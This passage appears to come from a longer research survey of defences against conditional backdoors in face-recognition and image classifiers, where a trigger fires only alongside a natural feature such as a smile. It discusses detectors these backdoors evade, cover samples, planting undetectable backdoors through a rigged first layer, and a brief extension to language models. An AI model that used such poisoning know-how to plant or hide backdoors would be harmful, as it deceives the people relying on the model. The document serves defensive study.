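The missing control would take little extra work. Relabelling the cover samples to the target class would make the same poisoned data produce an ordinary backdoor, and choosing the dirty samples by class instead of by rain would produce a source-specific one. If Beatrix detected the ordinary backdoor but missed both the source-specific one and the HCB, the cover samples would be a more likely cause of the misses than the shared feature.

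## Defences that do not need every sample of a class to be affected

A defence against an HCB must still work when the trigger fails on most pictures. Several newer defences might work, because they don't look for one small pattern that moves nearly every picture to the target class. Only one of them has a published result against an HCB.

### Isolate Trigger

*Isolate Trigger* (August 2025) reverses the search that Neural Cleanse runs for each possible target class. On face models, Neural Cleanse's search tends to produce the target person's features instead of the trigger.

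The newer method starts from the picture's own class. A generator learns a pattern $G$ that makes the model more certain of the correct name, and the defender subtracts it:

$$x' = x - G .$$

The defender pushes each picture out of its own class and records which class it lands in. In a backdoored model, many pictures should land in the target class, because the backdoor makes that class easy to reach. A clustering step then picks out the classes that pictures land in unusually often. The defender doesn't have to try each possible target in turn, so the search took 0.53 seconds per face picture, compared with about 250 seconds for Neural Cleanse.

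In a slower step, the defender locates the trigger in the picture by comparing the suspect model with a clean model they have trained on a small dataset. They then retrain the suspect model on pictures that have the reconstructed trigger and the correct label.

In a test on 83 people from PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs, the method found 99% of the classes infected by a backdoor called an HCB. The repair cut the attack success rate from 100% to 1.78%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

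However, the attack may not have been an HCB. In the paper's appendix, the researchers correctly describe an HCB as needing both sunglasses and a smile. But when they describe the experiment, they write that smiling expressions "serve as the trigger" and mention no second object that had to appear with the smile. They also leave the HCB out of a comparison of original and reconstructed triggers because, they say, this attack has no fixed trigger pattern, whereas a white square would have been one.

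The clean accuracy of 99.86% on 2,768 test pictures, or about four errors, makes this harder to interpret. If any natural smile activated the backdoor, the model would have misclassified nearly every smiling celebrity in the test set. Perhaps the researchers left smiling faces out of the clean test, or added artificial smiles that the model could tell from real ones. Or they may have used a second trigger and described the attack carelessly. Two of them, Shang Wang and Anmin Fu, also worked on the original HCB paper and presumably knew how the attack works. The paper does not report trigger-only or feature-only false activation rates, which would have settled the matter.

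### Why Neural Cleanse did better in this test

In the same test, Neural Cleanse had a true positive rate of 0.72, although it had raised no alarm in any of Ma and colleagues' runs. This could be because the attacks differed. If a smile alone activates the backdoor, a pattern that adds a smile would activate it on any face, and Neural Cleanse searches for patterns that work on every input.

The alarm rule probably matters too. In the PubFig test, Neural Cleanse labelled 95% of classes correctly. If one of the 83 classes was infected, it made about four errors per model, nearly all of which must have been false alarms. Ma and colleagues' version flagged no classes, so its alarm rule must have been much stricter. The PubFig test also used an improved search procedure and different photographs. The gap between 0.72 and zero is therefore weak evidence about which attack the researchers used.

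When the researchers applied Isolate Trigger to a clean face model, it produced a pattern that made the model identify 90.5% of pictures as the same person. They call this a natural backdoor, and finding one does not show that anybody tampered with the model. They also note that once a defender knows the target class, retraining with random images as stand-in triggers can reduce attack success to below 30%, so much of the repair may not depend on finding the real trigger.

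The method could still work against a genuine HCB, because it treats each picture separately and counts which classes the pictures move to. A smiling face would need only the white square to reach the target class, while an unsmiling one would also need a smile. The target class should be a common destination if half the faces smile, but it might not stand out if only one face in 15 has the feature.

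### Searching within a subgroup

A more direct approach is to look for the trigger only among pictures that share an attribute, such as smiling faces. No published detector appears to do this. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) comes closest, recommending that backdoor screening be evaluated within harmless subgroups because a filter with more false alarms for an unusual subgroup would exclude that subgroup's legitimate data.

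The formula for stamping a trigger on random pictures, $R = p\,s + (1-p)\,t$, shows why testing subgroups should help. Among smiling faces, the share $p$ with the feature is 1, so the measured rate $R$ equals the attack success rate $s$. The white square works on 92.6% of these pictures when the attacker has only supplied data. Neural Cleanse would still need a small change, because it normally looks for a pattern that works on more than 99% of pictures.

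Choosing the subgroup is difficult. With 40 yes-or-no attributes and 200 people, a defender who checks both values of every attribute needs $40 \times 2 \times 200 = 16{,}000$ searches instead of 200. Checking more subgroups also makes false alarms more likely. If each of the 80 subgroups has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a clean model, and these chances are independent, the defender gets at least one false alarm 55% of the time.

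When a subgroup is small, the defender also has few clean pictures to search with. The attacker can also choose a feature that the defender has not labelled, such as the patient's age in close-up pictures of skin.

According to Reese and colleagues, methods that reconstruct triggers assume a consistent trigger that is small in the model's internal representation, and struggle when the trigger resembles harmless patterns in the data. More than half of the TrojAI datasets suited such methods. Splitting the data by whether the person is smiling makes the white square a consistent trigger again, but the defender must first suspect that smiling matters.

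### Suppressing a class's own features

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) proposes a method that does not require guessing the feature. Many detectors compute a score for each class and look for an outlier. The target class's score reflects both the backdoor and the ordinary features of that class, such as the administrator's face. Another class with very distinctive ordinary features can score just as highly, so the target class no longer stands out. The method therefore suppresses each class's ordinary features when computing its score.

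A simple linear classifier shows the idea. Each class $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$, and the detector looks for the input $y$ of length 1 with the highest score $w_k^{\mathsf T} y$. In a clean class, $w_k$ is a combination of that class's training pictures. In the target class, it also contains a contribution $\alpha b$ from a poisoned picture $b$. The detector now considers only inputs at right angles to all the clean training pictures of the class. The highest possible scores become

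$$\ell_k = 0 \ \text{ for a clean class}, \qquad \ell_t = \lVert b_\perp \rVert > 0 \ \text{ for the target class},$$

where $b_\perp$ is the part of $\alpha b$ that the target's own pictures cannot account for.

In a deep network, the separation is only approximate. The defender uses about ten clean images per class to learn which internal features identify the class, then penalises the search for using them. This penalty can be added to several existing detectors, and it worked best in the tests with MM-BD.

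Yang and colleagues did not test an HCB, but adding the penalty to MM-BD is a natural candidate defence. MM-BD builds an artificial input from scratch and does not require one pattern to work on many pictures, so its search can combine a smile and a white square. Adding the penalty to Neural Cleanse looks less promising, because that search would still need one pattern that changes the predicted class of most pictures.

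The test closest to this attack used source-specific backdoors. In the harder version, the attacker also added cover samples, chosen by class instead of by a natural feature. The table shows how often each detector found the backdoor and identified the correct target, over ten models with five runs each.

| Models tested | MM-BD | MM-BD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch, no cover samples | 66% | 96% |
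| CIFAR-10, small patch, with cover samples | 40% | 70% |
| Traffic signs, one-pixel trigger, no cover samples | 72% | 96% |
| Traffic signs, one-pixel trigger, with cover samples | 38% | 68% |
| Clean CIFAR-10 models correctly passed | 86% | 96% |
| Clean traffic-sign models correctly passed | 76% | 86% |

The penalty helped in every row, but cover samples lowered detection by 26 to 34 percentage points with or without it. An HCB also needs cover samples, so they may partly explain why it evades detectors, whatever the role of the shared feature.

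An HCB attacker might try to defeat the penalty by choosing a feature that the target class nearly always shows, such as glasses on an administrator who never takes them off. Yang and colleagues tested a similar trick, using a patch from a dog's face as the trigger and "dog" as the target class. Detection stayed between 90% and 100%, even when the patch was mostly opaque. This is encouraging, but their trigger worked without any further condition.

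*CSO-LLM* (2026) extends the method to language models. It searches for words that push the model towards one class and penalises the ordinary features of that class during the search.

### Repairing the model without finding the trigger

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, try to remove a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. They compute a prototype $P_c$ for each class, which is roughly the average of the model's internal activity on clean pictures of that class. The direction from class $c$ to the target class $t$ is then

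$$V_c = P_t - P_c .$$

Whatever triggers it, a backdoor has to move a picture roughly along this direction. The defender trains the model further on clean pictures, with a penalty on movement along $V_c$. The repair does not assume that every picture with the trigger moves, so it could in principle apply to an HCB.

The tests used real sunglasses, along with tattoos and masks that the researchers added with software. Each object was a complete trigger, and each test covered ten people.

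| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 86.2% | 5.0% | 93.3% | 71.7% |
| Tattoo | 72.1% | 2.4% | 78.4% | 86.5% |
| Mask | 99.7% | 3.3% | 69.2% | 63.5% |

The repair suppressed all three triggers, but the repaired sunglasses model misidentified more than a quarter of ordinary pictures, so it would be of little use for controlling entry to an office. The further training also used clean pictures to raise the tattoo model's accuracy, so part of the change in that model's accuracy is unrelated to the backdoor.

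An HCB creates another problem for the standard version of the repair, which relies on Neural Cleanse to identify the target class. Neural Cleanse did not flag the target class in any of Ma and colleagues' models. A second version treats each class in turn as the target. It reduced the success rate of the sunglasses attack to 1.7%, but accuracy fell further, to 63.3%. Amula and colleagues tested neither version on a backdoor that needs both a trigger and a feature.

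### Comparing a model with trusted ones

A defender can also check whether a model behaves like clean models trained the same way. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection agency that tests a company selling model training. The agency orders a model and supplies the data and exact training instructions. It also trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models itself.

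For each test picture, the agency compares the class scores from the company's model with those from the clean reference models. It combines the differences into one distance per pair of models and takes the median distance to the clean models. A model that lies too far away counts as backdoored. The agency sets the threshold to maximise

$$J = \text{share of backdoored models caught} - \text{share of clean models wrongly flagged},$$

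which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing.

The method reached $J = 1.00$ on CIFAR-10 when the agency ordered adversarial training, which makes a model resist small changes to its input. With ordinary training, $J$ was 0.86, or two errors among 28 models. K-Arm, a detector that searches for small triggers, reached only 0.36 on the ordinary models and did no better than guessing on the adversarially trained ones.

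These backdoors were also quite different from an HCB. The attacker added a group of unrelated images to one class, such as a category of objects that CIFAR-10 does not contain. The model often classified other unfamiliar images into the poisoned class too, which probably made it easier to recognise as backdoored.

A well-made HCB changes much less on ordinary pictures, because the attacker trains it to answer them correctly. The comparison might still reveal small shifts in the scores for smiling faces, most likely with a test set full of them. The agency would also need HCBs among its own backdoored models to set a suitable threshold. Nobody seems to have tried this.

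The method suits someone who wants to check a contractor and has the compute to train 28 models. It cannot protect a victim whose own training data are poisoned, because the supposedly clean reference models would learn the backdoor too.

### Voting and training that resists poison

Ma and colleagues suggest having several non-colluding parties train models that vote on each answer, or using training methods that resist poisoning. How much voting helps depends on how the attacker introduced the backdoor.

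A company with clean data can defend against an HCB by hiring three contractors to train a model each and taking the majority vote. Suppose one contractor plants an HCB. When a smiling Maria wears the trigger sunglasses, that contractor's model outputs "administrator", but the other two output "Maria", which wins the vote. The attack normally succeeds only if two contractors plant compatible backdoors. The company pays for three models instead of one, but it doesn't need to know the trigger or the feature.

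If all three contractors train on the same poisoned pictures, honesty does not help, because every model learns the same backdoor. Voting could even improve it. If a backdoor activates in each model with probability $r$, and the models' errors are independent, it activates in at least two of the three with probability

$$3r^2 - 2r^3 .$$

When the feature is a smile and the attacker only supplies data, voting among models with independent errors would raise attack success from 92.6% to 98.4% and reduce false activation by the trigger alone from 9.6% to 2.6%. Models trained on the same data tend to make similar errors, so the real changes would probably be smaller, but voting would not remove the backdoor.

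A better arrangement gives each picture to only one model, so $r$ poisoned pictures can reach at most $r$ models. Training more than $2r$ models therefore guarantees that most are unpoisoned. However, the attacks in Ma and colleagues' experiments used far too many poisoned pictures for this guarantee to be useful. About 790 of the 5,261 face pictures were poisoned, so the defender would need at least 1,581 models, each trained on about three pictures.

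Splitting the data by supplier is more practical. Suppose 50 crowd workers each provide 2% of the pictures and one of them is an attacker. The company divides the workers into five equal groups and trains one model per group. The attacker's pictures make up 10% of one group's data, enough to plant a backdoor in that group's model, but the other four models are trained without them. This fails if the attacker controls accounts in at least three groups. Each model also has only a fifth of the data, which would hurt accuracy on a small dataset.

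Amula and colleagues point out that training methods designed to resist poisoning need access to the data and the training process, so they cannot help a customer who receives a finished model from a dishonest contractor.

Abad and colleagues re-tested several of these methods, but only against backdoors without a natural condition. One of them, PDB, has the defender plant a protective backdoor meant to override the attacker's. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, attacks still succeeded 22% of the time on average when the attacker had poisoned 5% of the data, and 34% of the time when the attacker had poisoned 0.5%. PDB failed completely on the larger ImageNet dataset.

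ABL did more damage to the model, whose average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 79.9% without poison, 53.1% with 5% poisoned and 17.9% with 20%. ABL looks for pictures that the model learns unusually fast. An HCB might escape it because a rule that requires both a smile and sunglasses should take longer to learn than one that requires sunglasses alone.

### How narrowly researchers test defences

The lack of HCB tests fits a wider pattern in the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. The most common test attacks were BadNets and Blended, which lays a faint image over the picture. Both date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most tests used visible triggers and mislabelled samples.

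Only nine papers in the review reported measuring how well the attack was hidden. About 58% of the reviewed papers considered an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it, which contradicts the claim in the review's introduction that researchers "almost never" test this. An HCB is partly such an adaptation, because it is designed to break an assumption that many defences rely on.

The review's results depended heavily on the choice of test. The researchers ran more than 3,000 experiments with the defences' default settings. On ImageNet, only Metasift kept clean accuracy high while bringing attack success close to zero. The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the model or failed to finish. When the researchers repeated one attack on one network, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences.

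Low poisoning rates cause similar problems. Yang and colleagues found that the detector UNICORN caught only 54% of BadNets attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, compared with a reported 95% at 5%. A good result for Isolate Trigger on 83 celebrities, against one attack that always succeeds, is therefore little evidence of how it would perform against weaker backdoors or other features, even if the attack really was an HCB.

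### Could one detector catch everything?

Researchers also use "conditional" for backdoors that appear only after someone compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) says no universal defence yet resists both these and traditional backdoors. There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a universal detector is possible.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that is almost impossible to detect, even for someone with every weight and unlimited computing power. The proof applies to networks that meet three conditions:

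- The first layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $A$ that shrinks $n$ input values to $m$, and training never changes this matrix.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

An honest trainer draws the entries of $A$ from a normal distribution. The dishonest one first chooses a secret list $z$ of $n$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$, and then draws a matrix for which $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

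$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax ,$$

so the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x + z$. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find two different inputs whose outputs are nearly as close.

The dishonest matrix looks almost exactly like an honest one. The statistical distance between the two kinds of model is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, and no detector's $J$ can exceed it. If the first layer shrinks the input a hundredfold, the limit is around 0.1 before those factors, so even the best detector would do only slightly better than guessing.

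This rules out a detector that reliably catches every backdoor in every network, but it does not show that HCBs are undetectable. The secret $z$ produces two inputs with nearly the same output, whereas an HCB changes the output to a class the attacker has chosen. An attacker who only supplies training pictures also cannot choose the first layer. The dishonest trainer departs from honest training only in how they draw the random matrix $A$, so a customer could prevent this particular attack by generating $A$ themselves.

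Bogdanov and colleagues describe an earlier result that is closer to an ordinary backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a trainer can plant a backdoor that lets small changes to an input alter the output. A user who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot efficiently detect it if, as most cryptographers believe, some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The HCBs that Ma and colleagues built have no such protection, and MM-BD flagged seven of the first ten.
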